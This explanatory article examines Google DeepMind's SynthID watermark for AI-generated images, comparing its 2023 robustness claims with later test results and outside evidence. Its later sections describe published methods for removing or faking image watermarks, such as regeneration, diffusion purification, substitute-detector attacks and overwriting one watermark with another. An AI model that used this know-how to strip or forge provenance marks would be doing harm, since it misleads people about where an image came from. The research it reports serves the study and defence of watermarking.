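# SynthID's 2023 claim that its image watermark survives common edits

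## What did Google claim for SynthID in August 2023?

SynthID, a system from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, marks AI-generated images with a watermark, a pattern in the pixels that people cannot see but matching software can detect. Google launched it on 29 August 2023 for pictures from Imagen, its model for turning written descriptions into images. In the launch post on DeepMind's website, *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, Gowal and Kohli (2023) wrote that the watermark would stay detectable after several everyday edits but "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations".

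People have long marked images in other ways, mostly with visible watermarks or metadata. A visible watermark, such as a photo agency's logo, needs no software to read, but it spoils the picture, and anyone can crop it off or paint over it. Metadata is information stored in the image file beside the pixels, such as who made the picture and when. A digital signature on the metadata can show whether someone has changed the image since. But metadata isn't part of the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and editing software can drop it by accident.

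An invisible watermark is part of an image's pixels, so copying the pixels also copies the watermark. It has to be too faint to see but strong enough to survive common edits, and these requirements conflict. JPEG compression, for instance, makes files smaller by discarding detail that people barely notice, which is also the kind of detail an invisible watermark uses.

A detector for such a mark typically scores how strongly an image's pixels match the hidden pattern, then flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of watermarked images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked images that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A detector that flagged every image would have a perfect true positive rate but be useless, so a figure for how well a watermark survives editing means little without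 the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of just 1%, a website that checked a million ordinary photographs would wrongly label 10,000 of them as AI-generated.

### The launch

Google released SynthID as a beta to a limited number of customers of Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building products on AI models. In Google Cloud's announcement of the same day, *Vertex AI extends enterprise-ready generative AI development with new models, tooling*, Vahdat and Yang (2023) called the feature experimental. Customers could choose whether to add the watermark, according to MIT Technology Review's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Launches Watermarking Tool For AI-Generated Images*.

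In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, promised the White House that they would develop watermarking for AI-generated images and audio. Google was the first of the seven to launch such a system, according to Engadget's *Google wants an invisible digital watermark to bring transparency to AI art*.

SynthID consists of two neural networks. The encoder produces a copy of a finished image with some pixels subtly changed, and the decoder checks images for the pattern of changes. Google trained the two together on a varied set of images. According to Gowal and Kohli, the training goals included identifying watermarked images correctly and fitting the watermark to the picture's content so that it is harder to see.

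During joint training, developers of systems like this commonly blur, compress or otherwise edit the marked images before passing them to the decoder. The encoder then learns to write patterns that survive those edits, but the patterns may not survive others. Google did not disclose which edits, if any, it had used in training SynthID.

The detector gave customers one of three answers:

- **Detected:** Imagen likely generated the image, or part of it.
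- **Possibly detected:** Imagen could have generated the image, and the user should treat it with caution.
- **Not detected:** Imagen is unlikely to have generated the image.

All three concern only Imagen. A picture from Midjourney, a rival model, would come back as "not detected", and so would a real photograph. Some coverage left this out. The BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline reprinted as *Google tests watermark to identify AI images*, said Google's software would let people find out whether a picture "is real or made by machine", but it couldn't do this for images from other companies' models.

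### Which edits the claim covered

In the central sentence of the launch post, Gowal and Kohli wrote that they had designed SynthID so that the watermark would "remain detectable, even after modifications like adding filters, changing colours", and saving with lossy compression (which discards some detail), the kind most common in JPEGs. A picture caption in the post also listed changes in brightness. A mailing-list copy of the post from its original address, Google DeepMind's *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (2023), has the same wording, so there is no sign that Google has reworded the claim since.

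Cropping and resizing are not on that list. Gowal and Kohli mentioned both as problems for other watermarks, writing that basic editing can crop out a mark in the corner of an image and that some earlier invisible watermarks "can be lost through simple editing techniques like resizing". They never claimed in the post that SynthID does better on either count, though a reader would naturally infer it.

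The omission of cropping and resizing matters because they pose a different technical problem. Every edit that Google named in writing leaves the picture's layout alone. A filter, a colour change or JPEG compression alters only the pixel values, so the decoder can look for the pattern where the encoder put it. Cropping removes part of the pattern and shifts the rest, and resizing recalculates the whole image on a new grid.

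Google's representatives went further in interviews. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of research and an author of the launch post, told the BBC that the software could still find the mark after someone cropped or resized the image or changed its colour or contrast. He also mentioned screenshots and rotation to MIT Technology Review. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told The Verge that SynthID was "robust to various transformations" and gave cropping and resizing as examples, according to the extract in ETCentric's *Google Introduces an AI Watermark That Cannot Be Removed* (2023).

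Kohli and Hassabis were telling reporters that SynthID survives cropping, and Axios' *Google debuts a new way to watermark AI-generated images* reported on launch day that cropping alone cannot remove it. But some outlets added cropping to DeepMind's written list of edits. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind unveils AI watermarking tool as political pressure mounts* (2023), for example, lists filters, colour changes and cropping, while the launch post lists filters, colour changes and compression.

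Google later added cropping to the list of edits on its product page. One version of the page, Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, dates from after November 2023, when the company extended the system to audio, and it repeats the launch wording without cropping. A later version, which also covers the text and video support Google added in May 2024, puts cropping first in the list of edits that the watermark survives. Google therefore made the change no earlier than November 2023, though the exact date is unclear. It gave no reason on the page. It may have improved the watermark, or it may only have written down what Kohli and Hassabis had already been saying.

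| Edit | Launch post, August 2023 | Kohli or Hassabis in launch interviews | Product page after November 2023 | Product page after May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colour changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brightness or contrast | Brightness | Contrast | No | No |
| Lossy compression | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cropping | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resizing | No | Yes | No | No |
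| Rotation and screenshots | No | Yes | No | No |

Resizing, rotation and screenshots came up in the interviews, but neither version of the page includes them. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, has no list of edits.

### The hedges and the gaps

The launch post made weaker claims than much of the coverage. ETCentric ran a headline about a watermark that "cannot be removed", and Axios described a method that Google said could label images "permanently". In the post, Gowal and Kohli called the technology a promising approach but wrote that it "isn't perfect". They said customers would be able to identify their images and "even some edited versions". Kohli told the BBC that this was an "experimental launch" and that the company needed people to use the system so it could learn how robust it was.

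The only evidence the post cites is "internal testing", which it says showed SynthID to be accurate against many common image manipulations. It gives no figures for this. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how strong each edit was and what share of watermarked images the detector still caught at a stated false positive rate. "Saving as a JPEG", for example, can produce anything from a copy that looks identical to the original to one that is visibly blocky. "Accurate" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to missed watermarks, false alarms or both.

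"Extreme" has the same problem, which matters more here because the main caveat depends on the word. Gowal and Kohli did not define it, so Google could call almost any failure extreme after the fact, and a critic could call it a broken promise.

The word also covers two different kinds of edit. One is so heavy that it wrecks the picture, and few people would blame a watermark for not surviving that. The other is a change that someone chooses because it defeats the watermark, and it might leave the picture looking fine. Unlike a designer who crops a photograph to fit a page, an attacker wants to beat the detector and can try one change after another until something works.

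Google Cloud's post made a stronger claim than DeepMind's, which does not mention deliberate attack. Vahdat and Yang wrote in the Google Cloud post that the watermarks were "tamper resistant" and "very difficult to tamper with, without damaging the image". This security claim can be tested by checking whether removing the watermark degrades the image. Hassabis also alluded to deliberate removal when he told The Verge that people might crop or resize images "to try and get around" simpler watermarks. Customers could therefore have expected protection against tampering or only against ordinary editing, depending on which post they read.

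Outsiders immediately questioned whether the watermark would survive deliberate attacks. McKay's *Google DeepMind Launches SynthID, a Groundbreaking Watermarking Tool for AI-Generated Images* reported that Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, said few or no watermarks had "proven robust over time". Zhao said that someone trying to pass off a deepfake as real would not stop at cropping, compression or colour changes. Zhao also noted that an attacker might want to discredit a real photograph as fake. Neither of Google's posts dealt with that directly, although a "detected" result is reliable only if nobody can add the watermark to a picture that Imagen did not make. A reader commenting on the Slashdot extract wondered whether a second image-to-image network could destroy the watermark, an idea researchers have since studied.

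Google DeepMind (2024) later stated such a limit in its May 2024 post on text and video, writing that "this technique" was not built to directly stop "motivated adversaries" such as hackers from causing harm. The sentence comes just before the part on video and appears to be about the text watermark, so it is weak evidence about images. Still, a similar sentence would have made the image launch clearer.

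Hassabis told The Verge that Google was saying so little about how SynthID works because the more it revealed, "the easier it'll be for hackers and nefarious entities to get around it". Bretous quotes the remark in *Spot The Fake*. Engadget had already guessed this reason, as had Gizmodo's *DeepMind Says It Has a Way to Identify AI Images*. It is a fair reason for keeping the networks private, since an attacker with a copy of the decoder can test changes against it at leisure. Hassabis was also admitting that Google had attackers in mind, even if the launch post left that out.

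It is a much weaker reason for withholding test results. Knowing what share of marked images a detector catches after JPEG compression would help an attacker very little, and knowing the false positive rate would help even less. Google published such figures in October 2025 for a variant of SynthID that it offers to partners. In August 2023, though, only Google and a limited number of its cloud customers had access to the detector, and everyone else had to trust Google's internal testing.

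## Does the watermark survive cropping, filters and compression?

Google's launch post lacked detection figures, which the company published two years later. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) reported that the detector for SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies, still flagged 99.98% of watermarked images after ordinary edits, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is a very strong result, and Google's training method makes it believable. But Google ran the test itself, and evidence from outside the company is much more limited.

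### Why a faint mark can survive

A faint watermark can survive editing because it covers the whole picture and the detector adds up the evidence from every pixel. In a much simpler scheme than SynthID, the encoder could make each pixel of a 512×512 image lighter or darker by one brightness level out of 256, following a secret random pattern. The detector would multiply each pixel by +1 or −1 according to the same pattern and add the results. The picture's own light and dark areas would mostly cancel out, but the watermark's small contributions would all add together.

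If brightness typically varies by 50 levels across the picture, a detector couldn't find the mark at any single pixel. But the mark's total over all 262,144 pixels is about ten times the random noise left over from the picture. With a threshold of about three times the noise, the detector would flag 0.1% of unmarked images and practically every marked one. Cropping the image to a quarter of its area cuts the ratio from ten to five, and the detector would still catch about 98% of marked images. It would catch only about 30% if the image were cropped to a sixteenth of its area.

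These numbers apply only if the detector compares the cropped piece with the part of the pattern it came from. If the alignment is off by a single pixel, the plus and minus signs no longer line up and the detector can't distinguish the mark from noise.

SynthID's encoder and decoder instead learn a better pattern together. Gowal and colleagues write the training goal like this:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

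$x$ is an image, $f$ is the encoder and $g$ is the decoder, which outputs +1 for "marked" and −1 for "unmarked". $\tau$ is a randomly chosen edit, such as a crop or a JPEG save, and $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong output. The first term penalises the decoder for outputting −1 when the edited image is marked. The second penalises it for outputting +1 when the edited image is unmarked. Without the second term, the decoder could get a perfect score by always outputting +1. The condition at the end limits visible damage, where $d$ measures how different the marked image looks from the original and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the designers will accept.

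The $\mathbb{E}$ in the formula is an average over images and edits. Averaging suits everyday handling, where nobody chooses an edit to damage the watermark. It doesn't guarantee that the watermark will survive an edit designed to defeat it. Gowal and colleagues treat such edits as a separate and harder problem. After training, engineers set the detection threshold to get the false positive rate they want.

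Google also has to trade robustness against invisibility and the size of the payload, a hidden message that can record, for instance, which company's model made the image. In the simple scheme, changing each pixel by two levels instead of one would double the strength of the mark but make it easier to see. SynthID-O's payload is 136 bits long. If the simple scheme divided its pixels among 136 bits, each bit would get fewer than 2,000 pixels, and the detector would read each bit correctly only about 81% of the time, even before any edit. SynthID's designers therefore train detection and payload reading as separate tasks, so the decoder can find a mark even when it can't read the whole message.

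The trade-off is worse for pictures with little detail to hide a signal in, such as a logo in a few flat colours or a black-and-white photograph. Gowal and colleagues write that demanding high quality on such images lowers robustness overall, and that leaving some of them unmarked can help significantly.

### What Google measured

To test robustness, Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They chose edits that anyone can make on a phone or in a social media app, and others that software makes automatically, such as compression. Human raters helped set the strength of the edits so that the pictures kept reasonable quality and the same content. The edits varied in strength within their ranges in the "random" setting and were all at their most severe in the "worst" setting.

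The researchers used a single threshold for all 30 edits, since a real detector has only one. They set it so that the detector wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked photographs after the worst-strength edits. They write that earlier studies often neglected this and so reported overly optimistic results.

"SynthID-Image: Image watermarking at internet scale" compared SynthID-O with seven published watermarking models. WAM, an open model from Meta, came second overall, with a true positive rate of 90.62% at random strength. The table gives the true positive rates by type of edit.

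| Type of edit | SynthID-O, random | SynthID-O, worst | WAM, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% | 84.00% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| Overlaid text or logos | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Quality loss | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Spatial (changes of layout) | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Combinations | 99.96% | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| All 30 edits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.37% |

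The launch claim covered filters, colour changes and compression, and SynthID-O performed almost as well after these kinds of edits as without them. It did more impressively on spatial edits, staying at 99.97% at worst strength, while StegaStamp, an older model that did very well against colour changes, noise and quality loss, fell to about 15%. At least this version of SynthID seems to have solved the alignment problem that makes cropping hard to survive.

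The watermark was weakest against combined edits. In every other group, it was missed no more than 0.04% of the time at the worst strength, so combinations must account for at least six in seven of all the misses. They are also closest to real life, where someone may crop a picture and brighten it before an app compresses it. The 98.06% detection rate for combined edits is still high, but it means about one miss in 50 images, compared with fewer than one in 3,000 for spatial edits alone.

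Suppose the overall figures held for a million marked images and a million unmarked ones, all edited at worst strength. The detector would miss 2,800 of the marked images and wrongly flag 1,000 of the unmarked ones, so about one flag in 1,000 would be wrong. At random strength, it would miss about 200 marked images.

But marked images may be much rarer than that. If only one image in 1,000 has the mark, then out of a million images the detector would flag 997 of the 1,000 marked ones and 999 unmarked ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong. For a detector in public use, Google can choose a stricter threshold, which would miss more marked images, or have the detector give no verdict in doubtful cases.

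The watermark's payload was more fragile than the watermark. After combined edits at the most damaging strength, the decoder read 89.46% of the bits correctly, leaving about 14 wrong bits in a 136-bit message. The researchers did not use error correction, which could repair some of this damage. Still, the detector may be able to flag an edited image even when the decoder can't reliably show where it came from.

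Image size mattered too. The main results are for photographs at 512×512 pixels, the size SynthID-O works at. When the researchers kept the photographs at their original sizes, which were smaller on average, they reported only that the worst-strength detection rate was above 97%. That could mean up to ten times as many misses as at 512×512. SynthID-O still beat the runner-up by about 17 percentage points.

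The robustness results would mean little if the watermark were easy to see, so Gowal and colleagues also asked people to look for visible flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. They made 1,000 pictures with Imagen in 25 categories, including logos, pencil drawings and black-and-white photographs. For each watermarking model, they collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones. Raters saw one version at a time. Because generated pictures can have flaws even without a watermark, the score was the difference in how often raters found flaws in the two sets. The researchers also included ten pictures with obvious flaws and threw out the ratings of anyone who caught fewer than 70% of them.

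SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws of all the models, and StegaStamp added the most, so SynthID-O did not get its robustness by using a stronger, more visible mark than its rivals. The visibility study included logos and drawings, but the robustness test used only photographs, so the 99.72% may not hold for a cropped logo or a compressed pencil sketch.

### How much the test proves

Google had an interest in a good result, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test because SynthID-O is available only through partnerships. But Gowal and colleagues also reported the weaker results, including those for the payload and for original image sizes.

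They also chose the edits, which probably helped SynthID-O against its rivals. They describe listing and tuning the relevant edits as a key part of building SynthID, so the system had probably trained on many of the edits in the test. The other models' developers had prepared them for different, often shorter lists of edits. The 16-point gap between SynthID-O and WAM may therefore reflect preparation more than better design.

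This is much less of a problem for the 2023 claim, because Google claimed only that the mark survives certain named edits. Training on crops and JPEG compression is a good way to make the mark survive those edits.

"Worst" is a more misleading label. It means the severe end of a range that Google picked, averaged over all the edits, but the severe end isn't always the hardest for a neural network. Gowal and colleagues make this point when they criticise other tests, noting that a network may cope with a 90-degree rotation but fail on a small tilt. The random setting covers milder strengths, but its results are averaged, which could hide a weakness at one particular strength.

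The test was also done two years after Google released its watermark to customers in August 2023, and it used a different variant, SynthID-O. Google may have improved the system a great deal in between. The results show that an invisible watermark can survive the edits Google named, but they don't show that the version launched in 2023 did.

### Evidence from outside Google

In the summer of 2026, a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several social media platforms, partly as screenshots, and its SynthID watermark was still detectable, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026). Kohli told reporters in 2023 that the mark would survive screenshots, and this case supports his claim, at least for the later system.

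OpenAI adopted SynthID for its own images in May 2026. That September, fact-checkers used the watermark to trace a picture of Britain's home secretary in a keffiyeh to OpenAI's tools, according to Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026). People had been sharing the picture on social media.

Cases like these can't be used to calculate a success rate, because failures usually go unnoticed. Fact-checkers can report on an image when the detector finds a mark, but if an edit has destroyed the mark, the detector gives the same result as for an image that never had one.

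The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that the detector missed a Google-generated image in a photograph of a screen. The testers could identify this failure because they knew where the image came from. Unlike a screenshot, which copies the pixels on the display, a photograph records them again, at an angle, with glare and its own compression. Together these changes are harsh, but people photograph screens every day. EBU also warned that heavy compression, filters or edits could cause problems, but gave no figures.

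Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped, according to EBU. Meta uses a different watermark, called Content Seal, so this isn't evidence against SynthID. Meta replied that its watermark should survive common edits but that heavy cropping may destroy it. That caveat is much like Google's about "extreme" manipulations, and just as vague.

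The tool used to check for the watermark can give a wrong result even when the watermark is intact. Most people check for SynthID by asking Gemini, Google's chatbot. Schenk (2026), a fact-checker at Lead Stories, showed in *Warning* that Gemini was applying its verdict on the first file in a chat to every later file. When Schenk uploaded a real photograph and then an AI-generated one, Gemini reported no watermark in either. In the opposite order, it reported a watermark in both. Google said on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and Schenk's own tests supported this. Anyone who tested edited copies in a single chat before then could have got meaningless results.

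The cause of false alarms is less certain. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector. We can't infer much about the false positive rate from five cases, since even a rate of 0.1% would produce about that many from 5,000 unmarked photographs. But each false positive can do harm by making a politician look like a liar.

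## Can image watermarks be removed or faked?

Researchers have removed most of the invisible image watermarks they have attacked and have faked several. *Generative Autoencoders as Watermark Attackers* introduced a general removal method in June 2023, almost three months before Google launched SynthID. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues later revised the paper, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published it in 2024 as *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*.

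### Rebuilding a picture without its watermark

A removal attack is a deliberate change that makes a watermarked image pass as unwatermarked. Zhao and colleagues proposed one called regeneration. The attacker adds random noise to the image to obscure the watermark, then uses a generative model to rebuild a clean image from the noisy one. The model has learned from enough images to restore a face or a tree, but nothing in its training leads it to restore the hidden pattern. The attacker doesn't need the detector or have to know which watermark the image carries.

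The simple watermark described earlier shifts each pixel by one brightness level, and its total signal is about ten times the noise left over from the picture. If an attacker adds noise that typically shifts each pixel by the full range from black to white, that ratio falls to about two. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would then catch at most one marked image in seven. Rebuilding the picture with a generative model can't raise that rate, because the model starts from the noisy version and can't recover information that the noise destroyed. For the same reason, the model has to guess much of the picture's fine detail.

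Zhao and colleagues proved a general limit on how well a watermark can be detected after an attacker adds noise to an image and rebuilds it with a generative model. In the simplest case, where the attacker adds the noise directly to the pixels, the limit depends on the size of the watermark's change to the whole image relative to the size of the noise. If the two are equal, any detector with a false positive rate of 1% must miss about 91% of marked images or more. The quality of the rebuilt image is separate from this limit and depends on the generative model, so the attack should degrade images less as models improve.

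In experiments, the regeneration attack removed three watermarks more than 99% of the time. StegaStamp was harder to remove, and Tree-Ring withstood the attack. Tree-Ring hides its pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from, so the mark shapes the content of the picture. The mark survives because regeneration keeps that content.

Zhao and colleagues wrote in an early version of their paper that "All invisible watermarks are vulnerable". They later narrowed the claim to "pixel-level" watermarks. SynthID is pixel-level because its encoder alters the pixels of a finished image, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

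### A limit on every detector

A month after SynthID's launch, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) published a similar theorem and a wider set of attacks in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*. Their main attack was diffusion purification, a form of regeneration that uses a diffusion model (an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures). Other researchers had developed purification as a defence, to clean images altered to fool a neural network.

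The theorem limits how well any detector can do once the attacker has purified the images:

$$\text{missed marks}+\text{false alarms}\ \ge\ 1-\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}}\right)$$

"Missed marks" is the share of watermarked images that the detector fails to flag, and "false alarms" is the false positive rate. $W$ is the average difference, over all pixels, between marked and unmarked images when they are paired as closely as possible. $\bar\alpha$ is the share of the image's signal left after the attacker adds noise, from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.

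At $\bar\alpha=0.5$ the square roots cancel, leaving $W/(2\sqrt2)$. For a very faint mark with $W=1$, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.62. The sum would be 1 for a detector that flagged images at random and 0 for a perfect one. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would miss at least about 62% of marked images. The minimum sum falls to 0.05 at $W=4$ and is practically zero for much stronger marks, so faint watermarks are the most vulnerable.

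The proof starts with one marked image and one unmarked image. Adding random noise turns each into a cloud of possible noisy images, and the clouds overlap more when the images are close together or the noise is heavy. If $d$ is the distance between the two images and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, the best possible detector's advantage over guessing is $\operatorname{erf}(d/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma))$. Purification shrinks the distance by a factor of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ and adds noise of size $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}$, which gives the fraction in the theorem. Because erf flattens out as $d$ grows, the detector's average advantage over many pairs can't exceed its advantage at the average distance $W$. Processing the noisy images can't make the two clouds easier to tell apart, so the limit still holds after the diffusion model has cleaned the images, and it would hold for any other cleaning method.

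Real watermarks are stronger than $W=1$. Saberi and colleagues measured the average distance between each image and its marked copy, which can't be smaller than $W$. RivaGAN, the faintest mark they measured, had an average distance of 4.19. At $\bar\alpha=0.5$, the guaranteed errors for that distance are only about 0.04, although they would be higher if the true $W$ is well below it. An attacker could raise RivaGAN's guaranteed errors to nearly 0.5 by adding more noise, at $\bar\alpha=0.1$, but the diffusion model would then have much less of the picture to work from.

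The theorem also leaves one defense possible, because its false alarm rate applies to unmarked images that have been through purification, and most real photographs haven't. A detector could look for traces left by the diffusion model and still give few false alarms on ordinary photographs. But it would wrongly flag real pictures that people had merely cleaned up with an AI tool.

### Which watermarks broke

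Saberi and colleagues marked 100 ImageNet photographs with each watermark, purified them, and measured how well the detectors could still separate marked from unmarked images. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random marked image a higher score than a random unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Watermark | Distance between image and marked copy | AUROC after moderate purification | AUROC after strong purification |
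|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 0.623 | 0.579 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 0.564 | 0.555 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 0.542 | 0.539 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 0.644 | 0.568 |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 0.966 | 0.781 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.58 | 0.976 | 0.928 |

Moderate purification brought all four faint marks below 0.65, where a detector is of little practical use. Blurring, compressing or re-purifying the attacked images did not restore these marks. Strength clearly matters across the whole table, but it doesn't fully explain the results, since RivaGAN is the faintest of the six and still held up better than two of the stronger marks.

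Saberi and colleagues call the changes to the pictures minimal, which seems generous. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the pictures with faint marks scored between 0.72 and 0.75 after moderate purification. The researchers also warn that strong purification may alter images too much for some uses. Their test used only 100 photographs per watermark, too few to measure how many watermarked images a detector would catch at the 0.1% false positive rate that Google used in its own tests.

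The researchers attacked StegaStamp and Tree-Ring differently. They trained a substitute detector on thousands of marked and unmarked images, then made tiny changes to each picture until the substitute misclassified it. The same changes usually worked on the real detector. Tree-Ring's AUROC fell to 0.14, meaning the detector usually scored unmarked images higher than marked ones. The attack could raise the scores of unmarked images as well as lower those of marked ones, so this figure probably reflects faking as well as removal. StegaStamp was more resistant, and the changes needed to make its detector no better than chance could be visible.

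This attack doesn't require access to the real detector, only a good supply of watermarked images, so keeping the detector private, as Google did with SynthID, would not be enough to prevent it. A defender can partly counter the attack by purifying suspicious images before checking them. Purifying raised Tree-Ring's AUROC from 0.035 to 0.891 against a weaker version of the attack, but the AUROC reached only 0.074 against the strongest version.

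### Faking a watermark

In spoofing, the reverse of removal, an attacker makes an unmarked image test as watermarked. This could discredit real photographs or make an AI company look responsible for an obscene picture that its model never produced.

Saberi and colleagues faked watermarks by having each system watermark an image of random noise, then blending that noise faintly into real photographs. The detectors picked up the watermark in the blended photographs. The attacker needs only black-box access, meaning they can use the watermarking system without seeing how it works. The attack made every detector they tested worse at telling watermarked images from unmarked ones. RivaGAN resisted best, but even its detector classified some of the fakes as watermarked at low false positive rates.

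Watermarking only images that a company's own model has generated, as Google did with Imagen in 2023, may not stop people from faking the watermark. Tree-Ring also works only on generated images, and the researchers got round this by having the generator produce a noisy picture. A company would need to stop people from obtaining marked images they can reuse this way, which is difficult if the public can ask its model for almost any picture.

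### Is a robust watermark possible?

Soheil Feizi, who led the Maryland group, said in an October 2023 Wired report, "We broke all of them", and of faint watermarks, "There's no hope". The university's AI institute, TRAILS, reprinted the report as *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*. The group's paper is milder, calling the design of a robust watermark "a challenging, but not necessarily impossible task", and the experiments support that conclusion better than Feizi's.

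The watermarks referred to as "all of them" did not include SynthID. Applying the theorem to SynthID required its $W$, which outsiders could not work out from anything Google had published. SynthID-O's low visibility in Google's later study suggests that it is nearer the faint end of the scale, although low visibility doesn't necessarily mean a small distance.

Yuxin Wen and Tom Goldstein, two of the researchers behind Tree-Ring, did not dispute the attacks when Wired asked them. Wen said the harm the study did to watermarking depended on what people had hoped watermarks could do. Goldstein saw watermarks as a way to catch less sophisticated fakery, and said, "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things." Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at UC Berkeley, expected watermarks to work best combined with other methods.

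Goldstein's argument depends on attacks staying difficult. Bars Juhasz, a co-founder of Undetectable, which helps people evade AI detectors, told Wired that companies like his could already offer quick watermark removal. Juhasz had a commercial reason to say so, but if companies do sell this service, their customers won't need any skill to remove a watermark.

Making the mark stronger may not be a complete answer either. The Kempner Institute's *Watermarking in the Sand* argues that an attacker could remove even a strong watermark by repeatedly making small random changes to a marked output and undoing any that lower its quality. If such changes can eventually lead to any of the many other outputs of equal quality, the result becomes a random choice among them, and the detector would flag it no more often than an unmarked output. The attack requires a reliable way to judge quality and could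 take a long time. The researchers demonstrated it on text models, so it is weaker evidence about images.

### The 2024 removal contest

*A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a NeurIPS contest that invited anyone to try removing image watermarks. The organisers included researchers who had attacked watermarks, such as Zhao, Saberi and Feizi, and researchers who had designed them, such as Wen and Goldstein. The contest drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. Teams in one track knew nothing about the watermarks, while those in the other knew the method but not its secret settings. The top five teams in each track removed the watermark from at least 89% of images on average while keeping the pictures in good condition.

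A team from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence won both tracks of the NeurIPS 2024 watermark removal challenge. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) reported in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* that they removed 95.7% of the marks without knowing the watermarking method and 96.3% when they knew it. Each track had 300 images, and the detectors ran at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same as in Google's tests of SynthID-O. The track with known methods used variants of StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, which had held up best against regeneration in 2023.

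StegaStamp's failure is especially informative because the watermark had survived many kinds of ordinary edits in Google's tests. The failure shows that a watermark can withstand such edits and still be easy to remove deliberately.

The contestants could submit their images for scoring up to five times a day in each track, which let them learn what worked. A real attacker might lack this advantage, though a public detector would give similar feedback.

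### One watermark over another

The fifth-place team used a different method to erase the StegaStamp mark from all 150 of its test images, writing another watermark over it (Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues, 2025, *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm*).

Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein tested the idea of attacking one watermark with another much more widely in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (May 2026). They reasoned that adding a watermark and removing one are nearly the same task, since both require a change that is invisible to people but detectable by software. They used six watermarks to attack eight, on two collections of images, for 96 combinations in all. They also trained a classifier to recognise which watermark an image carried, so that an attacker wouldn't need to know beforehand. The classifier was right 88% to 95% of the time, though on unfamiliar images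 it mistook about a third of the unmarked ones for marked.

The full attack, with the classifier choosing the weapon, gave very uneven results. These are the detection rates on one of the collections, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Original watermark | Images still flagged after the attack |
|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 2.9% |
| Stable Signature | 3.9% |
| Video Seal | 4.6% |
| StegaStamp | 22.2% |
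| Tree-Ring | 28.0% |
| ZoDiac | 46.4% |
| WAM | 86.2% |
| RoSteALS | 99.2% |

Bulychev and colleagues write that the attack reliably suppresses all eight watermarks, but the detector still flagged nearly every RoSteALS image. The decoder could no longer recover the RoSteALS message, because it read only about 75% of the bits correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The message in the attacker's new watermark was almost always readable, which would let the attacker claim to be the picture's source.

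Watermarks that survive everyday handling can still fail under attack. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes Meta's Pixel Seal as state of the art and notes that such watermarks persist through recompression and format conversion. But adding a second watermark nearly erased Pixel Seal. WAM, the runner-up to SynthID-O in Google's tests, survived the second watermark much better, but a regeneration attack that Bulychev and colleagues ran for comparison cut WAM's detection rate to 1.4%.

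The eight watermarks tested did not include SynthID. The most effective attack on watermarks added to finished images, as SynthID's is, was usually to apply the same watermark again. Anyone can do that if the encoder is published, but Google has kept SynthID's private.

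## Has SynthID itself been defeated?

Researchers have probably removed SynthID's watermark, though how reliably is unclear. One attack, UnMarker, reportedly cut the detection rate from 100% to about 21%. Another, MarkNull, removed the watermark from all 20 pictures in a test published in August 2026, but that result depends on a chatbot's answers about each picture. There is much less evidence that anyone can fake the watermark.

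### What Google tried to prevent

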